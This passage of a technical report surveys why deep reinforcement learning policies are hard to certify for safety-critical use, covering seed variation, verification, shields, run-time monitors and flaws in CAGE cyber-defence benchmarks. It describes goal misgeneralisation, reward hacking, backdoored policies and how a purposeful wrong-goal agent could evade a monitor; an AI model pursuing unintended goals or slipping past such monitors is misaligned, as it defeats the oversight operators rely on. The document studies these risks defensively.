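*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work from 2018 in which training with different random seeds produced learning curves that didn't overlap. It also cites work from 2021 in which, when a change had no benefit, comparisons based on five runs per task still showed an improvement more than half the time. More runs make the estimates more precise but require more computation. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 95 per cent confidence intervals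 of about ±90 per cent of the average score with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five.

An assessor approves one policy rather than an algorithm, so variation between training runs doesn't invalidate tests of the finished policy. But it does weaken evidence from other runs, such as published results or trials of an earlier version. It also weakens the argument behind the strictest level of DO-178C, that a careful process can be trusted to give a good product. A developer who trains 20 policies and submits the highest scorer should test it again on fresh episodes, because part of its score is probably luck.

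Policies with similar scores can behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) compared three runs on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. One policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop, then a larger jump. Hussing and colleagues warn that such differences make safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement may be due to chance rather than the developer's change.

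One remedy for differences between training runs, QED, keeps the policy's choices more random wherever two separately trained estimates of an action's value differ, and lets them become less random as the estimates converge. All runs therefore stay close to a common starting point for longer. Across 18 tasks, QED reduced the difference between runs about a hundredfold without loss of performance. Reducing it further lowered the return by about 5 per cent with one base algorithm and by more than 10 per cent with another.

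Variation isn't always this large. *DAGent* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve an existing language model at research tasks, and its scores had a standard deviation below 1.6 points across three seeds. The runs shared a pretrained model, which probably made them diverge less. With only three runs, however, a measured deviation of 1.6 on any one benchmark is statistically compatible with a true one of about 7. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) also reports little variation in offline reinforcement learning, though its average variances correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate.

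Results can also vary between random seeds without reinforcement learning. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a real robot arm to imitate people picking up a ball. With 100 demonstrations, the policy trained with one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The policy trained with another seed failed all 10, and failed all 10 again when re-tested.

### No part of the network matches a requirement

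All neural networks lack the traceability that DO-178C requires, because each weight contributes to many decisions. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) shows how closely those decisions are connected in deep RL. It tracked a DQN agent's preferred action in each state during training on Atari games. A single update, calculated from a small batch of records, typically changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states.

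*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) attributes these changes to updates that correct the network's output for states in the batch but also shift its output for states outside it. Errors in the estimated values then cause errors in the policy, and vice versa. Many of the affected choices may be between actions of nearly equal value, so the return may not fall much. PPO's clipping limits the change only for the observations in its records.

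Engineers normally test a program's parts separately, and after repairing one part they can argue that the others still work. An assessor of a policy network loses this evidence as well as code review, because no part of the network handles, say, only low fuel. Tests alone can't make up for the loss, so *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes formal verification as essential for safety-critical uses. A proof can cover untested inputs, but it needs a precise statement of what the policy must do.

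### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Any neural network can give poor answers on inputs unlike those in its training, and an intruder can create such inputs on purpose. An RL agent can also use the skills it has learned to pursue a goal that nobody intended, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Unlike reward hacking, this can happen even when the reward is correct.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a 2022 case in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. During training, "collect the coin" and "go to the end" had called for the same behaviour, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

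Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many exceptions an agent must see before it learns the right goal. In one of their tasks, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Let α be the share of training mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, and scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the ordinary mazes. It can lose at most 1 in each of the others, so on average

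shortfall ≤ α

If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the policy that goes to the corner. Testing on the same mixture of mazes can also miss the error, because with α at 1 per cent the wrong policy loses at most 0.01 from its average score, which is easy to overlook.

In experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen mazes kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the mazes. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a task with keys and chests, but about 1 per cent in a third task, with cheese and a dish.

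A partial remedy is to choose mazes by the agent's regret instead of at random. Regret is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. The training program estimates it for each maze and trains more often on mazes where it is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those mazes become more common. In the corner task, all the tested versions of this method learned the right goal when such mazes made up only 1 per cent of the original mixture. However, one version did worse than random selection on the task with keys and chests because it estimated regret badly. The method also depends on the simulator being able to produce cases that reveal the wrong goal.

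Behaviour outside training can also be orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then gave them choices between pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs, although the agents had never been trained to rank objects.

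Such regularity might help developers predict what an agent will do in new conditions. But a policy pursuing the wrong goal may also look purposeful, so a monitor that watches for erratic movement could miss it. Tests under the training conditions show that the agent is competent there, but they do not show which goal it has learned.

### Errors over a long sequence

An error rate that would be excellent for a single decision can be poor for a long sequence. If each step has an independent probability p of an error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

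1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the chance of error per decision would have to be about one in 100,000.

The formula accounts for errors but not for their consequences, which depend on whether the agent recovers. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an agent that recovers at once spends on average one step of a 1,000-step episode off course. If its first error instead puts it off course for the rest of the episode, the average is about 368 steps. In practice errors are rarely independent, because a mistake can lead to a situation that the agent hardly saw in training, where it is more likely to make another.

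*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* shows how much a robot arm's success can depend on recovering from missed grasps. The policies from the two runs with 100 demonstrations both usually missed the ball on their first grasp. One still reached it in 7 of 10 attempts, but the other did so in only 2 of 20. A test of first grasps alone would not have shown most of this difference.

The problem affects any system that acts repeatedly. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five language models on tasks that involve calling software tools, using ten random seeds for each model. Results were fairly stable for single requests but varied by up to about 3 per cent for longer exchanges, because early differences affected later calls. In flight simulation, *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer manoeuvres took more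 training and were more prone to error.

An assessor can't rely on the accuracy of individual decisions. Tests should cover whole episodes, including some that start just after something has gone wrong.

### Retraining and the validity of old evidence

A developer may retrain a policy because the equipment has changed or a test exposed a fault. Retraining changes the network's weights. Since different behaviours depend on the same weights, correcting one behaviour can damage others, and tests of the old policy may not apply to the new one.

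Correcting one behaviour in a trained policy can damage others. *REDIRECT* (2026) measured this while removing bad habits from robot policies. Training only on the correction left the robots with a success rate of 39 per cent. Replaying examples of behaviour worth keeping as well raised it to 86 per cent. For one model, the full method took about 15 minutes, compared with more than 15 hours for retraining from scratch. The method shortens only the training, and the developer still has to find out what else has changed. These policies had learned by imitation, so the problem extends beyond reinforcement learning.

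The order of training also matters. Brown and Young trained some agents on a second goal after the first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. An assessor may therefore need to know a policy's whole training history.

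Freezing the policy keeps the evidence valid for that policy, but its environment may change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should keep learning if they still receive a reward signal. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect new data and update the model in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated system made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

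Updating a policy every two hours works for a tool whose users can reject a bad suggestion, but it's hard to reconcile with the testing that a safety-critical function needs. A policy that lasts two hours would need 150,000 copies running at once to collect the 300,000 failure-free hours required for a Level C aircraft function. The developer would have to argue instead that the updating process can't produce an unsafe policy, which is much harder to support.

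### Learned controllers that have run real equipment

Despite these problems, deep RL has controlled physical systems. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2020 report of it steering stratospheric balloons and a 2022 report of it controlling a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research. Dharna and colleagues also mention data centres. These examples are the best evidence that learned policies can work outside games and simulations.

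The balloon and tokamak policies were trained extensively before use and then stayed fixed. Behdin and colleagues argue that the field's landmark deployments worked because their surroundings were stable or easy to simulate accurately, or because they were too brief or localised for conditions to drift far from those in training. A fixed policy remains the one that engineers tested, an accurate simulator makes those tests more informative, and a short run leaves less time for errors to build up. But success under these conditions is weak evidence that a system will work for years in changing surroundings.

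In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft used a system that keeps learning while it matches drivers to passengers. The system enabled millions of additional rides and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Before the full launch, Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems to compare their results. The system's developers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". A bad match mostly wastes somebody's time, so Lyft could let the system learn from mistakes that would be too dangerous in a chemical plant.

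Learned policies still rarely reach production in safety-critical industrial processes, according to *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026). *DEPLOY-RL* proposes a test that can approve a policy, reject it or abstain, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The test concentrates its samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, which makes it about twice as efficient as spreading them evenly. It also limits the chance of approving an unsafe policy, but only under deployment conditions that the developer has stated in advance.

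Each of the seven properties has a partial remedy of this kind, and none fully replaces the missing evidence:

| Property | Evidence lost | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stands in for the requirement | A high return as a sign that the policy meets its requirements | Measure the requirements separately; set limits on violations during training |
| The agent generates its own data | An audit of a fixed training set | Audit the simulator and test plans; train offline where good records exist |
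| Results vary between seeds | Results from other runs, and trust in the training process | Train many times and report the worst runs; test the chosen policy afresh |
| No part of the network matches a requirement | Traceability, code review and tests of separate parts | Formally verify precisely stated properties |
| Behaviour outside training is unconstrained | Tests under the training conditions | Train and test on cases that separate the intended goal from similar ones |
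| Errors compound | Accuracy on individual decisions | Test whole episodes, including recovery from mistakes |
| Retraining produces a new policy | Earlier tests and service records | Freeze the policy, or replay old examples and repeat the tests |

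## Can a learned policy be proved safe, or kept within safe limits?

Formal verification can cover inputs that tests miss. For a neural network, it starts with a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have for all of them. A program called a solver then searches for an input whose output breaks the property. The solver may find such a counterexample, prove the property by showing that none exists, or run out of time without an answer.

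The alternative to proving a policy safe is to limit what it can do, for example by blocking some of its actions. Both approaches suit physical machines better than computer networks, because engineers have good models of how machines move.

### A proof for a very small network

Suppose a neural network decides whether to restore a server. Its inputs are the strength of the latest alert, a, and how busy the server is, b, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units of the most common type, the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

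h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The network restores the server if y is above zero. The owner wants proof that the network never restores a busy server in response to a weak alert, which means y must not exceed zero when a is at most 0.4 and b is at least 0.6.

A solver can start by bounding each unit separately. Over these inputs, h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ is at least 0.2, so y is at most 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. This bound is too loose for the proof because no single input gives both the highest h₁ and the lowest h₂.

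The solver then splits the problem into cases. The second unit is always on, since b is larger than a, but the first can be on or off. In each case y is a simple linear formula, whose highest value is easy to find:

| | Alerts up to 0.4 | Alerts up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off: y = a − b | at most −0.2 | at most −0.3 |
| First unit on: y = 3a + b − 2 | at most 0.2 | at most −0.1 |
| Result | counterexample | proof |

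The counterexample is an alert of 0.4 on a fully busy server, which gives y = 0.2. If the owner accepts a weaker requirement that covers only alerts up to 0.3, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in that range.

Leading tools also combine bounds with splitting, but on much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that one such tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in that year's competition, an annual event in the field. Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the program that runs the network.

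### Why the general problem is hard

Every ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. A network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs could in principle have 2⁵¹² on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁴, but good bounds often rule out nearly all of them. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) found that only seven of the 500 units in one controller were undecided after a first pass, which leaves at most 128 patterns.

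No known method works this well on every network. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a solver can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the proof.

The proof has two halves. The first starts with a claim that a network can break its property, along with the on/off pattern that occurs when it does. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard methods can quickly check whether any permitted input satisfies them.

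The second half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a classic puzzle with true-or-false variables. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "X is true" or "Y is false", and at least one condition in every clause must hold. A network can represent the puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula 1 − x reverses a variable, and a single ReLU checks a clause:

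1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This equals 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Adding up the clauses gives their total number only when every clause holds. The inputs could also be fractions, so the network includes a further check for each one:

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

The result is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. So a solver that could always decide quickly whether the network can reach the full total could also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output.

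### From one decision to many

The number of inputs isn't the main obstacle for the plain CAGE Challenge 2 defender, because a computer could run the policy on every possible observation. Each of the 13 hosts has one of five codes, so there are at most about 1.2 billion observations. At a million a second, checking them all would take about 20 minutes. A developer could confirm, for example, that restoring the operational server is never the policy's top-ranked action unless that server's bits show an exploit.

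But this applies only to the bits, and an intruder may be present when they show nothing. A proof about single decisions also doesn't establish what will happen to the factory 20 steps later.

A proof about outcomes also needs a model of the environment. The solver works out every state that the policy and the model could produce one step after a set of starting states, then repeats the calculation from those new states. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps calculated.

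The exact sets of reachable states are usually too complicated to compute, so tools use simpler shapes, such as boxes, that are certain to contain them. A box also includes some states that can't occur, and these lead to more such states at the next step. After many steps the box may overlap the unsafe states even though the policy is safe, in which case the result is inconclusive.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show how the difficulty depends on the number of steps. They studied ReLU networks only four units wide, each of which takes its own output as its next input, as a combined model of a policy and its environment would. They asked how hard it is to decide whether any starting point in one region ever leads to another region:

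- If the question gives the maximum number of steps as a row of tally marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it gives the maximum in ordinary digits, a short question can cover an enormous number of steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete, and no method can solve every case in polynomial time.
- If there is no maximum, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

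Narrowing the network therefore doesn't make the problem easy. However, the proof uses networks designed to simulate a general-purpose computer, and an ordinary controller may be much easier to verify.

### Controllers that researchers have verified

Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard control tasks. The required property was false in four of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. These are some of the results:

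| Task | Hidden layers | Property | Time simulated | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 units | keep a safe distance | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a car | 1 of 500 units | reach a target position, heading and speed | 10 s | 79 s |
| Robot navigation | 2 of 64 units | reach a goal and avoid an obstacle | 6 s | 865 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 units | reach a given height | 5 s | no result |
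| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 units | stay under a speed limit | 40 s | no result |

In the cruise control task, the car in front brakes suddenly. The controlled car must stay behind it by at least 10 metres plus 1.4 metres for every metre per second of its own speed. The proof covers a range of starting positions and speeds, with the two cars initially between 79 and 100 metres apart.

None of the six tools in the comparison could verify the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. Network size alone doesn't explain the failures, since the steering controller had more units than the quadrotor's. The choice of tool and how the network is trained also matter. An older tool, CORA, verified the navigation controller in 265 seconds. A version with extra training to resist disturbances took CORA 7 seconds and CLIPPER 106.

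These proofs cover a few seconds of simulated motion, divided into short steps, and don't cover what happens between steps. A proof can cover a longer period if it shows that safety at one step implies safety at the next. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, learned from example doses rather than through reinforcement learning, but the method of proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

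Let c be the drug concentration when a dose is due, and f(c) the dose that the network chooses. In the model of the patient, a dose D raises the concentration by at most kD, where k is a constant for that patient. The network must satisfy

c + k f(c) ≤ C

where C is the highest safe concentration. A solver can check this condition because it involves only one decision and is linear in the dose. A second, machine-checked proof then extends the result to any number of doses. When a new dose is due, the earlier ones have already peaked, so their contribution can only fall. The new dose therefore can't push the total above C, and the same argument applies to the next one.

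The guarantee depends on the model, which treats the body as a single, evenly mixed volume. It also covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy the condition. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network treats infections. The second proof relies on the solver's result without a certificate that another program could check, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole argument.

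### Limits around an unverified policy

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to a violation. It has to consider more than the next step, because a car may be unable to avoid a crash well before it hits anything. The designer starts with W₀, the set of all states that don't break the rule, and then repeatedly removes states that offer no safe way forward:

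Wₙ₊₁ = all states in Wₙ where at least one action keeps every possible next state in Wₙ

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. A system that starts in the safe set will never break the rule, however bad the policy is. The shield protects even against a policy with a backdoor, provided that the harm the attacker wants would break the rule.

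The designer needs a correct list of the possible next states for every state and action, but not their probabilities. The shield also needs the current state, or must at least allow for every state that fits the observations. Sirman and colleagues note that control barrier functions do a similar job for machines that move continuously, using a small optimisation problem solved at each step.

Run-time assurance uses a monitor and a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. The learned policy stays in control until the monitor detects that the backup may soon be unable to keep the system safe. Suppose a vehicle has a top speed of 20 metres per second and its backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from top speed takes 40 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle can travel up to 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should hand control to the backup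 when a stationary obstacle is less than 42 metres away.

The vehicle then stops in time whatever the learned policy was doing, as long as the brakes and distance sensor work. This method requires no proof about the learned policy, but the backup must be safe in every situation where the monitor might switch to it.

A restricted action list is simpler and needs no model of the environment. The developer must enforce it from outside the policy, for example by giving the agent login credentials that lack the permissions for forbidden actions. The list can't prevent harm that results from a permitted action or from a failure to act.

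In CAGE Challenge 2, a developer could block the defender from using Restore on the operational server and leave the other 144 actions available. The defender could then never interrupt the factory by restoring that server. But it also couldn't evict an intruder with root access there, since Remove works only against ordinary user access.

Requiring human approval guarantees that certain actions don't happen without a person's consent, but it is useful only if that person has enough time and information to judge the request. Waiting for approval can also do harm. The CAGE defender loses 10 points for each step that an intruder disrupts the operational server, so a five-step wait for permission to restore it loses 50 points, while the penalty for the restore itself is 1 point.

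The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC later advised organisations to reserve human oversight for higher-risk activity and make sure they can halt an agent immediately, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. For energy grids, *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* proposes explicit thresholds at which a person must step in. A threshold limits how often people have to intervene, but somebody first has to decide which actions are risky.

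### What changes when the system is a computer network

A model of a car can rely on physics, but a model of a company's network would have to include its software, its users and an intruder whose methods nobody knows in advance. A proof about a defender in CAGE Challenge 2 would therefore apply only to the simulator and its scripted attackers, as a test there does.

Shields have the same problem. Suppose a business needs at least one of two web servers running, and restoring a server takes it offline for one step. If nothing else can stop a server, the shield only has to block a restore whenever the other server is down. If the model also allows an intruder to crash both servers at once, no action is certain to keep one running, and the safe set is empty. A shield could still enforce a weaker rule, that the defender must never take down the last running server, but the intruder could still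 crash both.

Run-time assurance lacks an obvious backup in network defence. A vehicle can often stop safely, but a network defender that stops acting leaves the intruder free to continue. Disconnecting every machine would contain the intruder but also halt the business. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in a hospital or a factory can be as disruptive as the attack.

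The harm also varies over time. Isolating a payroll server may do little harm mid-month but leave staff unpaid at the end of the month. The network traffic may not show this difference, so a defender has to get such priorities from the people who run the business.

### Adjusting a trained defender to new priorities

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) tested a way to change a defender's priorities without retraining it. They added login, database and front-end servers to CAGE Challenge 2 but left them out of the reward. A PPO defender trained on that reward protected the operational server but not the new ones.

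They then combined the trained policy with a second policy that favours actions protecting the servers the operator cares about:

π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_priority

α sets the second policy's weight. In the adaptive version, α is 1 when the defender detects an attack's impact on one of those servers and 0 otherwise. For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues retrained defenders with a bonus for protecting the servers.

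The table gives their results when the priority was availability, which depends on all three types of server. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on those servers, and lower is better. The score is the ordinary CAGE reward, where zero is perfect. Episodes were longer on the larger network, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Defender | Damage, 16 hosts | Score, 16 hosts | Damage, 46 hosts | Score, 46 hosts |
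|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.56 | −8,343 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.61 | −588 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Priority policy only (α = 1) | 0.09 | −5,492 | 0.08 | −29,726 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.48 | −2,974 |

On the small network, retraining outperformed the adaptive method on both measures. On the larger one, retraining largely failed to protect the chosen servers, while the adaptive defender still protected them. However, its ordinary score there was worse than that of a defender that only watched, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as balanced and practical. With availability as the priority, the adaptive defender protected the chosen servers at the expense of the rest of the network.

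The method doesn't guarantee anything either. It changes which actions the defender is likely to choose, and the adaptive version responds one step after a server is compromised. The operator still has to work out which servers matter.

### Ranking actions by risk

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, whereas a defender has to persuade an organisation to accept the risk of changing systems it depends on. Chismon set out a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these often involve advising a person rather than changing a system directly.

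The NCSC's longer-term plans need more than advice. Its proposed national defence system, Cyber Shield, would use AI agents that system owners can authorise to make safe and significant changes in real time, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. (Despite the name, it isn't a shield in the technical sense used above.)

Chismon therefore called for research into how to prove deterministically that "low risk" actions really are low risk. He asked, for example, whether AI could analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or examine a program's code to identify every network call it could ever make. A defender could then block all the program's other connections without breaking it.

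Such proofs would concern the organisation's systems, not the defender's neural network. If blocking a connection is harmless in every situation, even a badly trained policy can do no harm by blocking it. Code analysis could prove more than traffic logs, because it could in principle cover everything a program might do, while logs record only what has already happened. A year of logs could miss a backup connection that the organisation uses only when its main data centre fails, and the organisation might need that connection during an intrusion.

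## How do these difficulties show up in network defence?

Trained network defenders show many of the weaknesses described so far even when nobody tampers with them or tries to deceive them. The broadest evidence comes from a *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), which reviews 66 papers that apply deep RL to security. Vyas, whose thesis calls backdoors a central obstacle to deployment, co-wrote it.

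### Eleven pitfalls in 66 papers

The reviewers' search found 1,603 papers. They kept those that had appeared in a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year, and then those whose main contribution was a direct use of deep RL in security. This left 66 papers, dating from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and agreed on 81.5 per cent of their judgements. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they chose the milder verdict.

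| Pitfall | Papers with a clear case | Papers with a partial case | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't show that training had settled before it stopped | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Leaves out training settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Doesn't examine variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Ignores information hidden from the agent | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Doesn't fully define the decision problem | 4 | 35 | 59% |
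| Ignores change, such as new attacker behaviour | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Credits the policy with gains that may come from the task's design | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Doesn't justify deep RL over simpler methods | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Uses an oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Models the security task incorrectly | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumes conditions that don't hold in practice | 10 | 9 | 29% |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 counting partial cases, and about three counting only clear ones. The most common pitfall, at 71.2 per cent, was policy convergence, the first row of the table. Readers of a paper with this pitfall can't tell whether its policy had converged. Among clear cases, the most common pitfall was failing to examine variation between runs.

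Seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence. The rest cover tasks such as detecting intrusions, disguising malware and finding flaws in websites, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the literature on defender agents.

McFadden and colleagues also trained PPO defenders on MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE Challenge 2. Training lasted 2.5 million steps under four groups of settings, with 20 runs each. Scores had levelled off by the end under the default settings and with a different clipping limit, but were still rising with a different learning rate or discount factor. A training length that is long enough for one group of settings can therefore be too short for another.

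Next, they changed who moves first within each step. Zero is a perfect score:

| Order during training | Score when the defender moves first | Score when the attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 |
| Mixed | −19.9 | −28.4 |

A defender that moved first in training lost about four times as much when the attacker moved first. Real networks have no turns, so a developer can't know which order will apply. Varying the order during training removed most of the loss.

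In another experiment, the defender faced a different attacker from the one in its training:

| Attacker during training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against B-line lost more than five times as much against Meander, although both scripts attack the same 13 hosts with the same actions. A defender trained against both had some protection against the worst results, but did worse against each attacker than the specialist trained only against that attacker. Against a mixture of attackers, it scored only 1.2 points better than the B-line specialist, well within the margin of error, although McFadden and colleagues describe it as the best defender in that setting.

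### Does the score measure defence?

CAGE Challenge 4 is a larger successor to Challenge 2. Five defender agents protect an enterprise network with simulated users. Episodes last 500 steps, and some actions take several. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the challenge using the two defenders with public code and trained policies, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They first reproduced both published scores to within about three points.

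The score distinguishes a working defence from none. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, compared with −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL. Smaller differences are harder to interpret.

One reason is that the simulator discards any order given to a busy agent and returns no error message. A Restore keeps an agent busy for five steps. If the simulator discards a Restore order, the team still loses a point. The observation described in the challenge's documentation doesn't include whether an agent is busy, so KEEP and H-MARL get this information from elsewhere in the simulator and wait until the agent is free.

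Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL and reran the same 100 episodes. The score fell from −136 to −282, although the simulator executed the same actions at every step of every episode. The whole difference came from penalties for restores that never happened. A researcher who built a defender from the documentation alone could lose a similar number of points without defending the network any worse.

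Each restore that does happen also deducts a point, which the documentation's reward tables omit. These penalties make up 41 per cent of KEEP's loss. In the paired tests, KEEP scored 51 points below H-MARL, and about 40 of those points correspond to KEEP's additional restores. Penalising restores is reasonable because they interrupt service, but it means that most of the gap reflects how often the two defenders restore machines rather than how well they keep intruders out.

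Chance matters as well. A policy draws its actions at random, and the challenge's evaluation program fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the policy, so the same defender gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times through the same 100 episodes and split the variation into two parts. The standard deviation from the policy's own draws was 59.4 points, and the standard deviation between episodes was 21.0. Variances add, so the policy's share is

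59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) ≈ 89%

The total standard deviation is about 63, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.3 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each entry would need about 1,400 episodes to establish a difference of that size with 95 per cent confidence.

Retraining adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and retrained KEEP with three random seeds, producing policies that scored −317, −219 and −190. Only one of the three reached the published score. Their audit applies only to CAGE Challenge 4. In Challenge 2 every action finishes in one step, so the problem with busy agents can't arise.

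Bates and colleagues found a different gap in the scores for Challenge 2. If an attacker takes over a host and the defender cleans it within the same step, the simulator calculates the reward after the cleaning, so the compromise isn't counted. Their alternative, the ground truth score, counts the compromised hosts partway through the step and again at its end, and takes the higher number. This score doesn't depend on the reward, so researchers can use it to compare agents trained on different rewards.

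They used it to test whether simpler rewards produce better defenders. The sparse reward in the table gives one point for each step in which the attacker is still in the user subnet and has compromised no further hosts. It has no penalties for particular machines or actions. Each column averages 25 training runs on MiniCAGE, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

| | Sparse reward | Standard CAGE reward |
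|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts per step, on average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised hosts per step, worst 5% of episodes | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Root takeovers in the enterprise subnet, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Root takeovers in the operational subnet, per episode | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Agents trained on the sparse reward kept attackers out of important servers far more often. They also used Restore less, although nothing penalised its use. Bates and colleagues recommend such rewards as the default and describe the resulting policies as less risky. The policies were less risky in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator they also tested, and the advantage grew with the size of the network. In MiniCAGE, however, the worst episodes were worse under the sparse reward, and attackers disrupted the factory's server about nine times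 as often, so a factory owner might reasonably prefer the standard agent.

An owner's priorities can also go directly into the measure. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, define the loss of resilience over a period as

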